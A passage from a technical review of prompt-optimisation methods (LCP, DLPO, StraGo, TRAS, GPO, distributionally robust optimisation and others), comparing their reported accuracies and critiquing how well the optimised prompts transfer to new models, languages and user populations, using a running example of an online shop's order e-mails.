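Choosing by training score is risky when the training set has only 50 questions. A prompt with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of almost six points on a set that small, and the program picks the highest score from many prompts. Li and colleagues used no validation set, because each task has at most 250 examples and they kept most of those for testing. In a side experiment on two tasks, they set aside validation questions and found training accuracy no higher than validation accuracy, so they reported no overfitting. But the correlation between the two scores was only about 0.5, so the prompt with the best training score will often not be the best on new questions. The test results are sound, since the test questions played no part in the choice.

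*DLPO* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds a similar comparison to TextGrad. It splits earlier prompts into a better and a worse half by training accuracy and samples from both. The optimiser model must adopt features found only in the better prompts and remove those found only in the worse ones. DLPO also has a useful safeguard that LCP lacks. If the gap in accuracy is below a set margin, the model is given only the better prompts, so it does not have to explain a difference that may be due to chance.

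Adding this comparison let the search reach a target accuracy on two maths benchmarks in fewer rounds, with GPT-4o-mini as the task model and GPT-4o as the optimiser. This is the only test of the comparison on its own. The full DLPO system also makes smaller edits as the search goes on, occasionally accepts a worse prompt, and deletes needless sentences, so we cannot tell from its final accuracy how much the comparison contributed.

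### Moving a prompt to another model or language

LCP can also adapt a finished prompt to a new task model. To do this, it picks only questions that the old model answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. The old model's success suggests that the question and its answer key are sound, so the failure is more likely to come from a mismatch between the prompt and the new model.

Li and colleagues tested adapting prompts from Claude 3 Haiku to the stronger Claude 3 Sonnet, from Sonnet to Haiku, and from Sonnet to Llama 3 70B. They compared the adapted prompt with the old prompt, unchanged, and with one that LCP had developed from scratch on the new model. The table gives win rates over the 17 tasks, followed by the average of the published accuracies, for prompts chosen by training score.

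| Move | Adapted prompt | Developed from scratch | Old prompt unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku to Sonnet | 67.7% (accuracy 82.0%) | 38.2% (74.9%) | 50.0% (78.5%) |
| Sonnet to Haiku | 52.9% (67.9%) | 44.1% (67.3%) | 64.7% (68.4%) |
| Sonnet to Llama 3 | 52.9% (61.3%) | 55.9% (61.7%) | 41.2% (58.7%) |

(The paper also gives results for last-round prompts, but it seems to list the scores of the unchanged prompts against the wrong tasks.)

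Adaptation has a clear lead only in the move from Haiku to Sonnet, where it won every comparison on language understanding but only half of those on algorithmic tasks. Much of that lead comes from the low scores of the prompts developed from scratch on Sonnet. They average 74.9% in this comparison, although the same method on the same model averaged 81.5% in the main experiment. On snarks, they scored 51.0%, compared with 71.0% in the main experiment. Measured against the main experiment's scores, adaptation brought almost no gain.

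When the model changed from Sonnet to Haiku, the old prompt did as well as either alternative without any further search. A developer who changes models should therefore test the old prompt first and adapt it only if the score is disappointing. As with PrefPO, a stronger optimiser model helped. When Sonnet wrote the prompts for Haiku on four tasks, the prompts that scored best on the training data averaged 71.0% accuracy, compared with 67.4% when Haiku wrote its own.

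To adapt prompts to different languages, Li and colleagues used XCOPA, a set of questions in 11 languages about which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. The program picked questions that the model got right in English translation but wrong in the original language. In 7 of the 11 languages, the adapted prompt did better than no added prompt, an optimised English prompt, and a translation of that English prompt. Its average gain over no added prompt was 1.4 points.

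The translated prompt did worse than no prompt in every language, by five points on average. This matters to a shop that plans to translate its instructions for Spanish customers, although the test covered only one prompt and one kind of question, which is weak evidence for a general rule. Translating the questions into English worked better. With no added prompt, translated questions averaged 87.8%, compared with 86.6% for LCP on the original questions, and scored higher in 8 of the 11 languages. The paper names Swahili and Southern Quechua as the languages where LCP beats translation, but its figures show translation ahead on Swahili, by 83.6% to 80.8%. LCP was ahead on Quechua, Haitian Creole and, by a fraction of a point, Italian. Translation requires an extra model call for every question.

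### Comparing failures with successes from the same group

A comparison of whole prompts uses little more than one score per prompt, while each run of the task model produces a right or wrong answer for every input. Koh, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization*, use these individual results. They work at LinkedIn, where they needed to correct the prompts of a language model that grades search results. Their method follows the way an engineer debugs a program:

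1. Run the current prompt on the training examples and record features of each run, such as the type of question, the length of the answer and whether its format is valid.
2. Find a group of similar examples with many errors.
3. Add examples from the same group that the prompt handles correctly.
4. Show both kinds to a language model, along with a description of the group, and ask for an edit to the prompt.
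5. Keep the edit only if accuracy on the validation set rises.

A shallow decision tree finds the groups. It splits the examples again and again by yes-or-no questions about their features, and at each point chooses the question with the highest information gain:

H(S) − (|S₁|/|S|) H(S₁) − (|S₂|/|S|) H(S₂).

Here S is the set before the split, S₁ and S₂ are the two parts, and |S| is the number of examples in S. H is the entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the share of wrong answers. It is 0 when all answers are right or all are wrong, and 1 when half are wrong.

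Suppose the shop's prompt fails on 20 of 100 e-mails, which gives an entropy of 0.72. Of the 25 e-mails that mention an invoice, 15 fail, compared with 5 of the other 75. Splitting on that feature gives an information gain of 0.21. Splitting the e-mails into 50 long ones with 11 failures and 50 short ones with 9 gives a gain of only 0.002. The tree therefore splits on invoices, and the language model receives some of the 15 failures alongside some of the 10 successes. Only the successes label the order number, so the model may add a rule for unlabelled numbers. The developer can also read the path through the tree as a plain description of where the prompt is weak.

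Koh and colleagues tested one such edit on HotpotQA. GPT-4.1 mini both answered the questions and wrote the edits. The researchers used 2,000 questions for training, 500 for validation and 500 for the final test, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the key exactly. The original prompt scored 51.4% on the test set.

| Examples shown to the model | Answers repaired | Answers broken | Gain in points | Accuracy after the edit |
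|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures and successes from a group found by the tree | 54 | 9 | +9.0 | 60.4% |
| Failures only, from a group found by the tree | 35 | 19 | +3.2 | 54.6% |
| Failures and successes drawn at random | 52 | 14 | +7.6 | 59.0% |

The gain is the number of repaired answers minus the number broken, divided by 500. For the full method, that is 45/500, or 9.0 percentage points. Without the successes, the edit repaired fewer answers and broke twice as many.

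In most of the group's failures, the model had found the right fact but returned it in a sentence or with a description attached. The successes were bare names and years. After seeing both, the language model wrote a rule to return only the exact short answer as it appears in the text. A model that sees only failures has to guess which parts of the current behaviour the correct answers depend on. Seeing successes from the same group makes this easier to judge, because they differ from the failures in little except the fault.

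The advantage over using failures alone is larger than the choice of test questions would explain. The two prompts can differ only on the questions where at least one of the edits changed the original result, which number at most 117. A net difference of 29 answers among 117 would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. But each version ran only once, and the same model might write a better or worse edit on another try.

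The tree's advantage over random examples is much weaker, at 1.4 points, or seven questions, while the 95% interval for the tree's own gain runs from 6.0 to 12.0 points. In an exact paired test, a lead of seven would be significant only if the two prompts differed on nine questions or fewer. They probably differed on more, because each edit changed more than sixty results. Koh and colleagues accept that the difference is within the noise and point instead to the tree's smaller number of broken answers, but 9 against 14 is also a small difference. A developer could reasonably start with random failures and successes, and build a tree if the edits prove too vague or if someone needs to know which inputs they affect.

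The tree then found another group, whose answers were too short because they left out a qualifying word or phrase. The language model's edit to fix this overcorrected. On the validation set, it repaired 7 answers and broke 36, lowering accuracy from 64.0% to 58.2%, so the program rejected it. The model had seen successes this time too, so including them does not guarantee a safe edit. A handful of examples from one group also cannot show how an instruction will affect all the other groups.

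Only one edit was kept, so the experiment hardly tests repeated improvement. The fault it measured was also easy to fix, since almost any method that examines the outputs would detect answers in the wrong form. MIPROv2 and GEPA, both limited to light settings that changed only the instruction, reached 59.4% and 57.0% on the same test questions. Koh and colleagues describe their result as competitive with these optimisers, not better.

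### StraGo: counting what an edit breaks

The idea of learning from successes is older than Contrastive Reflection. In each round, *StraGo* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) draws three successes and three failures from the whole training set. A language model explains why each one succeeded or failed and proposes concrete steps for improving the prompt. A different model, Claude, scores these steps, and the best ones are used to revise prompts. The program then merges a prompt based on a success with one based on a failure. Unlike Koh's method, it does not require the two examples to be similar.

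Wu and colleagues measured two rates, the share of previously right answers that a new prompt breaks (b) and the share of previously wrong answers that it repairs (r). If the starting accuracy is a, accuracy changes by

(1 − a)r − ab.

When a prompt already gets most answers right, a revision can break more answers than it can repair. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, GPT-4 started at 77.8% accuracy, so breaking 1% of its right answers would cancel out repairing 3.5% of its wrong ones. APO, an earlier optimiser that learns only from failures, repaired 90 answers but broke 95, so accuracy fell slightly. StraGo repaired only 70 but broke 41, and accuracy rose to about 80%.

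Removing the successes from StraGo lowered accuracy on two tasks, and by more than removing the failures did. On MedMCQA, another medical test, the optimiser made bolder edits without the successes. The share of right answers broken rose from 4.35% to 8.10%, the share of wrong answers repaired rose from 12.3% to 16.0%, and accuracy fell from 67.2% to 66.0%. On TREC, which sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, the prompt broke slightly more answers and repaired far fewer, and accuracy fell from 87.2% to 84.2%.

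These scores are somewhat too high because Wu and colleagues ran the five prompts with the best validation scores for each method on the test questions and reported only the best result. They treated every method the same way, so the ranking may still hold, but this selection could explain a difference of about one point on MedMCQA.

### TRAS: telling the optimiser what to keep

*Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (Davari, Garg and colleagues, 2025) presents TRAS, which uses successes to protect sentences that already work, rather than as a source of new ideas as StraGo does. TRAS builds on PromptAgent, a search guided by criticism of failures. Davari's team noticed that such a search often deletes a useful instruction while fixing something else and has to rediscover it later. In TRAS, a language model therefore reads the successes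 as well and lists the parts of the prompt that the next version must keep or strengthen. TRAS also merges several independent critiques, so that one odd comment has less influence.

With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the task model, PromptAgent averaged 64.0% over five tasks. The average rose to 68.9% with the list of parts to keep, 67.2% with merged critiques, and 70.5% with both. TRAS also used slightly fewer model calls than PromptAgent, despite the extra critiques.

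Learning from successes helped only once the prompt was reasonably good. TRAS did worse when it began protecting parts of the prompt in the first two rounds than when it waited three or four rounds. A strong model may answer an easy question correctly despite a poor prompt, and the language model that explains the success will then attribute it to instructions that had no effect. Protecting those instructions keeps the search close to a bad starting point.

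The same approach gave larger gains when the prompts moved to a new model. Davari and colleagues took prompts they had optimised on GPT-3.5 Turbo and continued the search on GPT-4o, this time protecting useful parts from the start. The table gives accuracy on GPT-4o, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Old prompt unchanged | Search with failures only | Search with failures and successes | Full TRAS |
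|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal judgement | 74.2% | 73.8% | 75.8% | 76.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 58.2% | 75.1% | 81.7% | 84.5% |
| Questions about a table of penguins | 95.8% | 92.3% | 96.7% | 98.0% |
| Similarity of biomedical sentences | 72.2% | 76.1% | 83.7% | 88.3% |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 80.3% | 78.7% | 85.3% | 87.5% |

The search that used only failures made the prompt worse on three of the five tasks, while including successes led it to improve the prompt on all five. LCP's adaptation procedure also selects failures on the new model and has no step to preserve what already works there. This may be one reason the adapted prompt scored below the unchanged one in 23 of 51 comparisons (17 tasks in each of three moves between models), but that is only a conjecture because the two experiments used different models and mostly different tasks.

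The test sets were small, with 40 to 200 questions. The drop from 95.8% to 92.3% on the penguin task is about three questions out of 79. Running the search five times shows how much its results vary, but all five runs used the same test questions, so the repetition does not make up for the small test sets.

### Comparing two attempts at the same input

Even two similar e-mails differ in ways that may explain why the model succeeded on only one. *ContraPrompt* (Rishav, Pujari and Rastogi, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing two attempts at the same input. The task model gets up to three tries at each training example, with a short comment after each failure. Across four benchmarks, between 20% and 37% of the examples that failed on the first try succeeded on a later one. A language model then compares the written reasoning from a failed and a successful attempt and writes the difference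 as a general rule. The program sorts these rules by the kind of input they apply to and adds only the relevant ones to the prompt for a new input.

ContraPrompt beat GEPA on all four benchmarks, by 8.3 points on HotpotQA, 7.1 on graduate-level science questions, 2.2 on a test of data-protection law and 0.7 on BIG-Bench Hard. Removing the comparisons lowered its average performance by 16% in relative terms. Showing the language model only the final answers, without the reasoning, lowered it by the same amount, so for this method the useful information is in the reasoning steps. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes a related system that compares a model's runs with extended reasoning on and off, and distils the difference into a fixed prompt.

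The two attempts are not perfectly matched, because the comment was available only for the later one. A comment such as "Think more carefully" may have caused the success, in which case the rule describes the wrong cause. Rishav and colleagues instruct the language model to ignore the comment's effect, but they acknowledge that this separates it out only approximately. A cleaner test would repeat the question without any comment. The method also cannot compare attempts on an input that fails every time, so the program groups those failures by type of error instead.

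### Inputs unlike the training examples

Contrastive Reflection, StraGo and TRAS all took their test questions from the same datasets as their training questions. Their results show that including successful examples reduces the damage an edit does to familiar kinds of input, but not whether the resulting prompts work better on a new population. Neither these three studies nor LCP tested typos or reworded inputs.

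The optimised prompt that Davari's team printed for the penguin task shows why the distinction matters. It contains a table of penguins and giraffes with their ages, heights and weights. The test questions concern the same animals, so the table does little harm there and may help. For a user with a different table, however, the prompt would contain false data, and scores on the original dataset would not show the problem. A language model that reads the successes might recommend keeping the table.

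*APEER* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how methods that compare prompts perform on new data. Its program revises a prompt for ranking search results in response to criticism, then revises it again after showing the language model pairs of better and worse prompts. The study optimised prompts on 100 queries from MS MARCO and tested them on eight other collections, including scientific papers about COVID-19, tweets and news articles. On a 100-point measure of how well the first ten results are ordered, the optimised prompts beat a hand-written prompt by an average of 1.1 points with GPT-4, 1.8 with Qwen2 72B and 5.3 with Llama 3 70B.

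So the prompts carried over, but the comparison between prompts may have contributed little to that. When Jin and colleagues removed the comparison, the score with Llama 3 fell by only 0.6 points on each of two test sets. Both sets use the same collection of passages as the training queries, and the study did not repeat this test on the eight new collections.

DLPO's results on new data also don't isolate the effect of any one change, because both tests used the full combination. Prompts that DLPO developed on an object-counting task scored 93.9% on GSM8K's maths problems, compared with 83.3% for TextGrad's prompts from the same task. When the prompts were developed on BigGSM, a harder set of word problems, the difference on GSM8K was 0.6 points. DLPO also uses "robustness" to mean that a search gives similar results from one run to the next, rather than that a prompt works on varied inputs.

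Successes can also protect only the behaviour that the available examples require. If the shop has e-mails only from private customers, an edit adding "return exactly one order number" could pass validation and then fail on the first business e-mail with twelve orders. A decision tree cannot find the business group either, because the examples include no business e-mails. Koh and colleagues do let a developer name protected kinds of input and reject any edit that harms them beyond a set limit. They left this check out of the HotpotQA experiment, so its value on varied inputs remains unmeasured.

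## Testing and improving prompts on data from a different population

A prompt can score lower on new data because it doesn't suit that data or because the new data is harder. To tell these apart, a developer can optimise one prompt on the original data and another on the new data, then test both on the new data. If the second prompt does much better, the first fits the original data too closely. If both do equally badly, optimising on the original data didn't cause the lower score.

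In 2023, Li and colleagues (not the team behind LCP) tested how well optimised prompts work on data from a different population. They used APE with GPT-3.5 on 30 pairs of source and target data, drawn from six kinds of task. In the three tasks where large gaps appeared, each search had 36 training and 36 validation examples, and each test set had 150. They ran every search five times on different samples and averaged the results.

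Their results for reviews show why it matters to also optimise prompts on the new population. On Flipkart, prompts optimised on Yelp scored 78.4%, which was 6.7 points below the 85.1% that the same optimiser achieved when run on Flipkart data. Comparing the Yelp prompts only with their own 79.7% score on Yelp would have shown a drop of just 1.3 points.

| Source and target | Prompt from the source, tested on the target | Target's own prompt | Difference |
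|---|---|---|---|
| Flipkart to Yelp (reviews) | 69.1 | 79.7 | −10.6 |
| Amazon to Flipkart (reviews) | 85.6 | 85.1 | +0.5 |
| DROP, numerical answers to text answers | 20.1 | 63.1 | −43.0 |
| DROP, text answers to numerical answers | 57.7 | 51.9 | +5.8 |
| PIQA to OpenbookQA (common sense) | 69.2 | 80.1 | −10.9 |
| OpenbookQA to SocialIQA (common sense) | 79.9 | 75.6 | +4.3 |
| MNLI to ANLI (language inference) | 45.4 | 46.0 | −0.6 |

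DROP is a reading test, scored here by word overlap with the right answer; the other rows show accuracy. ANLI's examples were written to make language models fail, yet a prompt from the ordinary MNLI set did as well on them as ANLI's own prompt, so hard inputs and a poorly matched prompt are separate problems. On two of the targets, a prompt from another dataset clearly beat the target's own, though with 150 test questions, a lead of 4.3 points is only six or seven questions.

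The averages also hide large differences between runs. On Yelp, the standard deviation was 8.7 points for prompts optimised on Flipkart and 0.7 for those optimised on Yelp. A developer who runs the search once may therefore get a prompt that works well on new data or one that fails badly, and can't tell which from its score on the source data.

### Why some prompts carry over

APE infers its prompts, including the output format, from the source examples, and some of the failures are visible in the prompts. The best Flipkart prompt specifies a "binary classification" of a product review as positive or negative, but the task also has a neutral label. A model that follows this prompt gets every neutral Yelp review wrong. The collapse on DROP probably has a similar cause. An instruction inferred from numerical answers is likely to require a number, which is useless when the question is who won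 a match, whereas one inferred from text answers can be general enough to allow numbers too.

Li and colleagues looked for a measure of the data that would predict such failures. They compared how often each label occurs in the two groups, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence

D = Σ P_s(y) log(P_s(y) / P_t(y)),

where P_s(y) and P_t(y) are the shares of label y in the source and the target. If half the source reviews are positive and half negative, while the target has 80% positive and 20% negative, D is 0.22. They also ranked words by frequency in each group and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

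Both measures worked fairly well for reviews. Amazon was the closest dataset to Flipkart on both, and its prompts scored higher on Flipkart than those from any other outside dataset. For common-sense questions, the label measure failed. PIQA's label distribution is much closer to SocialIQA's than OpenbookQA's is (0.38 against 1.59), yet PIQA's prompts scored 68.9% on SocialIQA while OpenbookQA's scored 79.9%. The labels in these datasets are only the letters of the answer options, so their frequencies indicate little about the questions. Word similarity was also unreliable. SocialIQA's wording is slightly closer to OpenbookQA's than to PIQA's, but its prompts scored 8.9 points below OpenbookQA's own prompts on OpenbookQA and only 1.6 points below PIQA's own on PIQA.

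Li and colleagues suggest that OpenbookQA's prompts did so well elsewhere because varied source data covers more of what the target contains. In samples of equal size, OpenbookQA had 58% of the distinct words found across the three datasets, compared with 51% for PIQA and 43% for SocialIQA. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three datasets, and PIQA's prompts did slightly worse on OpenbookQA than those from the less varied SocialIQA. All these measures are based on the data rather than the prompt. Reading the prompt for assumptions about topic, labels or answer format takes less work, and would have caught the missing neutral label.

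### Generalized Prompt Optimization

A developer often has inputs from the new population before anyone has labelled them. Generalized Prompt Optimization (GPO), the remedy that Li and colleagues propose, uses these inputs in four steps:

1. A language model writes six prompts, each from a different part of the labelled source data.
2. The task model answers every target input with all six prompts, and the most common answer becomes a provisional label.
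3. The program keeps a target input only if enough prompts agree on its label. The threshold was five out of six for reviews and common-sense questions, and two out of six for DROP.
4. APE runs on the source examples mixed with the newly labelled target examples, which the program repeats as needed to make the two groups equal in size.

The next table shows how the single best prompt from each method scored on the target. "APE with target inputs" means that the model was given unlabelled target examples when it wrote the prompts, but nobody tried to label them.

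| Source and target | APE | APE with target inputs | GPO | Target's own prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp to Flipkart | 78.4 | 80.3 | 80.5 | 85.1 |
| SocialIQA to OpenbookQA | 71.2 | 77.5 | 78.7 | 80.1 |
| DROP, numbers to text | 20.1 | 16.1 | 27.7 | 63.1 |

GPO improved all three target scores, and the source scores changed by about a point at most. On the first two targets, however, showing the model unlabelled inputs raised the scores nearly as much. A developer can try that first, since it only adds some text to one request.

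A majority vote over all six GPO prompts raised Flipkart accuracy to 84.5%, compared with 81.3% for a vote over APE's prompts, but it takes six model calls per review. A plain hand-written prompt scored 80.0% on Flipkart, about the same as GPO's best single prompt. On DROP's text answers, the hand-written prompt scored 37.1, well above GPO. With GPT-4 as the task model, GPO raised the single-prompt score on Flipkart from 77.5% to 85.3% and cut the standard deviation between runs from 13.7 to 2.7 points. Much of its benefit there may come from avoiding the occasional very bad prompt.

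### When agreed labels are wrong

Requiring agreement raised the accuracy of the provisional labels from 81.9% to 94.2% on Flipkart and from 69.8% to 84.3% on OpenbookQA. On DROP's text answers, the accuracy rose from 3.6% to 3.7%.

Checking for agreement can only reveal errors that some prompts make and others don't. All six prompts come from the source data and may share its assumptions. In the shop example, six prompts developed to extract an order number from private customers' e-mails might all return the first number from a business e-mail that lists twelve. The next search would then treat that wrong answer as correct. The threshold also discards inputs on which the prompts disagree, which may be the ones least like the source data.

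Before using such labels, the shop could check thirty of them by hand. That is enough to discover that nearly all are wrong, though too few to distinguish 94% accuracy from 90%. Li and colleagues also found that performance on the target generally fell as they replaced more of its labels with wrong ones.

GPO needs inputs from the target population, so it can't prepare a prompt for customers who haven't arrived yet.

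### Distributionally robust optimisation

Another approach guards against a whole range of possible populations. Distributionally robust optimisation, as *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises it, minimises the worst-case risk over a set of distributions around the observed one. For prompts, this means choosing the p that maximises

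min over Q in U of E[r(LLM(p, x), y)], with (x, y) ~ Q.

The ambiguity set U contains every distribution within a chosen distance of the observed distribution P. For each prompt, the program finds the distribution in U that gives the lowest score, then picks the prompt whose lowest score is highest.

Suppose prompt A gets 95% of common e-mails and 60% of rare ones right, while prompt B gets 85% and 80%. If q is the share of rare e-mails, the overall scores are

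A: 95 − 35q and B: 85 − 5q.

When 20% of e-mails are rare, A scores 88% and B 84%, so ordinary optimisation chooses A. The two score the same when a third of e-mails are rare, and B is better above that. If the shop wants protection against any share from 10% to 40%, it should choose B, because both prompts do worst at 40%, where A scores 81% and B 83%. That choice loses four points on the shop's present mix of e-mails. If the shop expects the share to stay below 30%, A is still better, with a worst case of 84.5% against 83.5%.

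The choice between A and B therefore depends on how large the developer makes U. If distance is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q from P, the choice changes from A to B at a radius of about 0.05. The developer can't tell from the present data whether 0.05 is too cautious or not cautious enough. That depends on how the population may change, which is easier to discuss as "up to 40% business customers" than as a divergence.

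This distance also limits the method to changes that reweight inputs the developer has already seen. If the shop has no e-mails with several orders, no distribution in the set will include any, however large the radius. Wasserstein distances, which measure how far one distribution must move to become another, do allow unseen inputs close to the observed ones. To use them for prompts, the developer would have to define a distance between e-mails and know the right answers for the new ones.

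A common simplification, group distributionally robust optimisation, maximises the score on the lowest-scoring of the groups that the developer has defined in advance. This is equivalent to maximising the lowest score across every possible mix of those groups. In the example, the lowest group score is 60% for A and 80% for B, so the method selects B.

### DRO-InstructZero

*DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) applies the idea to an existing optimiser, InstructZero, which searches over short lists of numbers. An open model, Vicuna, turns each list and five worked examples into an instruction, and ChatGPT follows that instruction on 20 validation examples. A statistical model predicts which list to try next. The robust version works on two tasks at a time. It shifts weight towards the task with the lower predicted score, within a fixed limit, and uses these weights to choose the next list.

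On 32 small tasks, such as translating words, sorting them and finding rhymes, the robust version raised mean accuracy from 71.9% to 75.6%. It did better on 18 tasks, equally well on eight and worse on six. The lowest score on any task was 15% for both versions.

These results do not test a change of population, because the adversary in the algorithm changes the balance between tasks, while each final test uses held-out examples from a single task. The paper says that some tasks typically have different phrasing in validation and test data, but it neither describes nor measures the difference. The algorithm also returns the instruction with the highest ordinary validation score, so its last step selects for average performance.

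The paper's largest claims conflict with its own detailed results. The abstract reports a rise from 61.3% to between 85% and 90% for rewriting text in a formal style, and a rise of about 25 points for debugging code. The per-task table shows 63% to 68% for formal rewriting and 50% to 60% for debugging. The tables that should compare ordinary with shifted data are mostly blank. The text also defines the ambiguity set by Kullback-Leibler divergence, but the implementation uses a Wasserstein distance. The modest average gain is usable evidence about performance on ordinary data, but the paper does not establish whether its prompts work better for new users.

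### Choosing or mixing prompts for known groups

When the groups are known and the candidate prompts are already written, choosing for the worst-case group requires no search. In *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied medical and financial questions that people might ask in different ways, for instance in English or Chinese, or with more or less knowledge of the subject. They tested 55 system prompts (standing instructions that apply to every request) on five models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. A language model scored the answers for diluted information, completeness and usefulness for action.

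Their method can assign a weight to each prompt instead of picking one. Suppose prompt C gets 90% of private customers' e-mails and 60% of business e-mails right, while prompt D gets 60% and 90%. Either prompt alone has a worst-group score of 60%. If each e-mail gets C or D with equal probability, both groups average 75%. A standard linear program finds the weights that minimise the largest loss over all groups and measures, and Xu's team also required the average loss to stay within 0.5% of the best single prompt's. Random mixing only evens out the averages, and half the business e-mails still get the worse prompt. A shop that can recognise business customers should give them D and private customers C, which brings both groups to 90%.

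Compared with using no system prompt, the mixture reduced the worst loss by 13.7% and the mean loss by 13.1%. Since the two fell by almost the same proportion, much of the gain may come from simply having a good system prompt. The mixture still beat every single-prompt choice on the weakest quarter of the results, for all five models in both subjects. But only the underlying questions were new in testing, and the groups were the same as in development. The study therefore shows how to serve known groups more evenly, but not whether the mixture would work for new ones.

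### A 2026 test that includes GPO

The closest thing to a replication of GPO is much less encouraging. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) ported GPO from the original code and ran it alongside APE, GEPA and several other optimisers. Gemma 3 12B classified online comments as toxic or not, using prompts written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The labelled training comments mentioned men, women, Christians or no particular group. Comments that mentioned other groups, such as Muslims or black people, were available without labels. However, they chose the final prompt using labelled validation data from every group, which makes the problem easier than the one GPO was designed for.

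Each prompt's score was its balanced accuracy, which gives toxic and harmless comments equal weight, on the group where it did worst. The seed prompt scored 66.5%. None of 36 other prompts, including three from GPO and 11 simple edits of the seed, could be distinguished from the seed by this score. The best appeared to gain 1.9 points, but if all 36 were just as good as the seed, the best would still appear to gain 2.7 points on average by chance.

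One of the 36 came from a run of ProTeGi (another name for APO) that used training labels from every group, and it was no exception. Perhaps no prompt could have gained much on this task. The seed was also a sensible instruction with a rule for doubtful cases, whereas APE in the 2023 experiments had to infer the whole task from examples. GPO may be more useful for repairing a poor inferred prompt than for improving a reasonable one, though three prompts on one task are too few to establish that.

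Results were better on a different task, which used sentence pairs from ten genres. Two optimised prompts raised the score on the worst genre by 3.2 and 3.8 points, although no training examples came from it. The validation data did include that genre, so the population was not completely new. Both gains disappeared or reversed on two other task models.

### How a worst-group score can mislead

Marchenko and Somov also show that a worst-group score can understate an improvement. In a version of the toxicity task with six languages, Amharic started lowest at 72.1%. One GEPA prompt raised it to 78.2%, but German fell from 77.7% to 74.5% and became the lowest. The worst-group score therefore rose by only 2.4 points, although Amharic gained 6.1. A developer should report both figures.

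Scoring each label separately causes a different problem, because a gain on one label can hide a loss on the other. One APE prompt raised accuracy on harmless comments mentioning black people by 22 points, largely by flagging fewer comments. The share of toxic comments it caught in that group fell from 82.4% to 60.8%, and balanced accuracy for the group barely changed, from 67.7% to 67.9%.

Worst-group scores are also noisy, because each group contains only part of the test data. In these experiments, choosing the best prompt by its worst-group score gave a gain from luck about three times as large as choosing by balanced accuracy on the whole test. The robust choice between prompts A and B has the same problem. If the shop has 100 e-mails and 20 of them are rare, scores of 60% and 80% on the rare e-mails mean 12 and 16 correct answers, so the choice depends on a difference of four e-mails.

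### New topics and harder versions of a task

Optimised prompts can carry over to new topics on a recent model. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used GEPA to improve an agent based on GPT-5.4 that searches documents and writes reports with citations. The 24 training tasks, 24 validation tasks and 500 test tasks shared no topics across the three sets. The reward was zero for a wrong answer and otherwise depended on the quality of the citations. On the test tasks, the reward rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.107). Two more prompt searches also produced significant gains.

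The validation score had risen much further, from 0.672 to 0.874. Nearly half of the winning prompt was a list of answers to training questions, but these don't seem to explain the difference, since they brought no extra reward even on the questions they came from. Lumer and colleagues conclude that the validation gain was inflated because GEPA had picked the best of several candidates using only 24 tasks and a noisy judge.

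GEPA's prompts also helped on new topics when it received a separate assessment of each aspect of the citations, but they did worse than the seed when it received one overall number. This comparison used only two searches for each kind of feedback. The study also did not optimise a prompt on the new topics, so it does not show how much better such a prompt would be.

Results are less favourable on harder versions of a task. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) optimised prompts on puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five and seven. It also tested prompts optimised on GSM8K on two other sets of arithmetic problems. Across the six test sets and four small models, a plain request to think step by step averaged 66.0%, TextGrad's prompts 65.1%, and those from REVOLVE, a related optimiser, 66.8%. Both optimisers rewrite prompts using written feedback, and on average they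 gained almost nothing over the plain request.

Fu's team attributes poor results on new data to prompts that grow longer while their rules become narrower. For a counting task, "list each item before counting" applies to every input, but a rule that tomatoes are vegetables helps only when tomatoes appear. Their method, TextReg, discards feedback that concerns only particular examples and calls for a shorter or more general rewrite when a prompt grows or narrows. Its prompts averaged 70.6%. The searches ran on a different model from the four in the test, so the scores combine the effects of new data and a new model.

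Optimised prompts can do poorly on new tasks even when the subject stays the same. In *System Prompt Optimization with Meta-Learning* (2025), prompts from ProTeGi and another optimiser did worse than a default system prompt on unseen reasoning tasks, including when they had been optimised on other reasoning tasks. *TRPrompt* (2025) compared three systems trained to write a prompt for each maths question, and all three lost accuracy on datasets they had not trained on.

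### Preference-based and contrastive optimisers

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a preference-based or contrastive optimiser's prompts on a new dataset against prompts optimised on that dataset. Singhal and colleagues drew PrefPO's training, validation and test questions from the same task in each experiment. APEER and DLPO, which compare better prompts with worse ones, were tested on new datasets, but not against prompts optimised on those datasets.

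The closest evidence on prompts built from preferences concerns varied requests within a single dataset. Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026), in *Towards Spec Learning*, had a language model turn about 20 preference pairs into written principles and then into a system prompt. In several specialised fields, such as secure programming, responses written with these prompts often beat those of a model trained by DPO on about 1,000 pairs. On a dataset of general requests, the prompt scored 0.55, barely above chance, against 0.70 for DPO. Krishnan and colleagues explain that preferences across very different tasks do not reduce to a small set of rules. All their test pairs came from the same datasets as the 20 examples, so they did not test rules from one field on requests from another.

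Real changes in what users ask are also harder to study than a switch between two datasets. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026), which compares users' requests with the data used to fine-tune a model, notes that nobody has yet studied robustness to such changes at scale. New users may also prefer different replies, which matters for a preference-based optimiser. For example, business customers might prefer a bare list of order numbers, while private customers like a friendly confirmation. A test on business e-mails would then need business customers to compare the replies themselves, because a judge using the old criteria would still favour the friendly one.

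## Testing and improving prompts under rewording and a change of model

Even if a shop's customers stay the same, one of them will mistype an e-mail, a colleague may tidy the prompt, and the provider will eventually withdraw the model. Researchers call a prompt "robust" when it still works after any of these changes, but each change needs its own test because a prompt that passes one may fail another.

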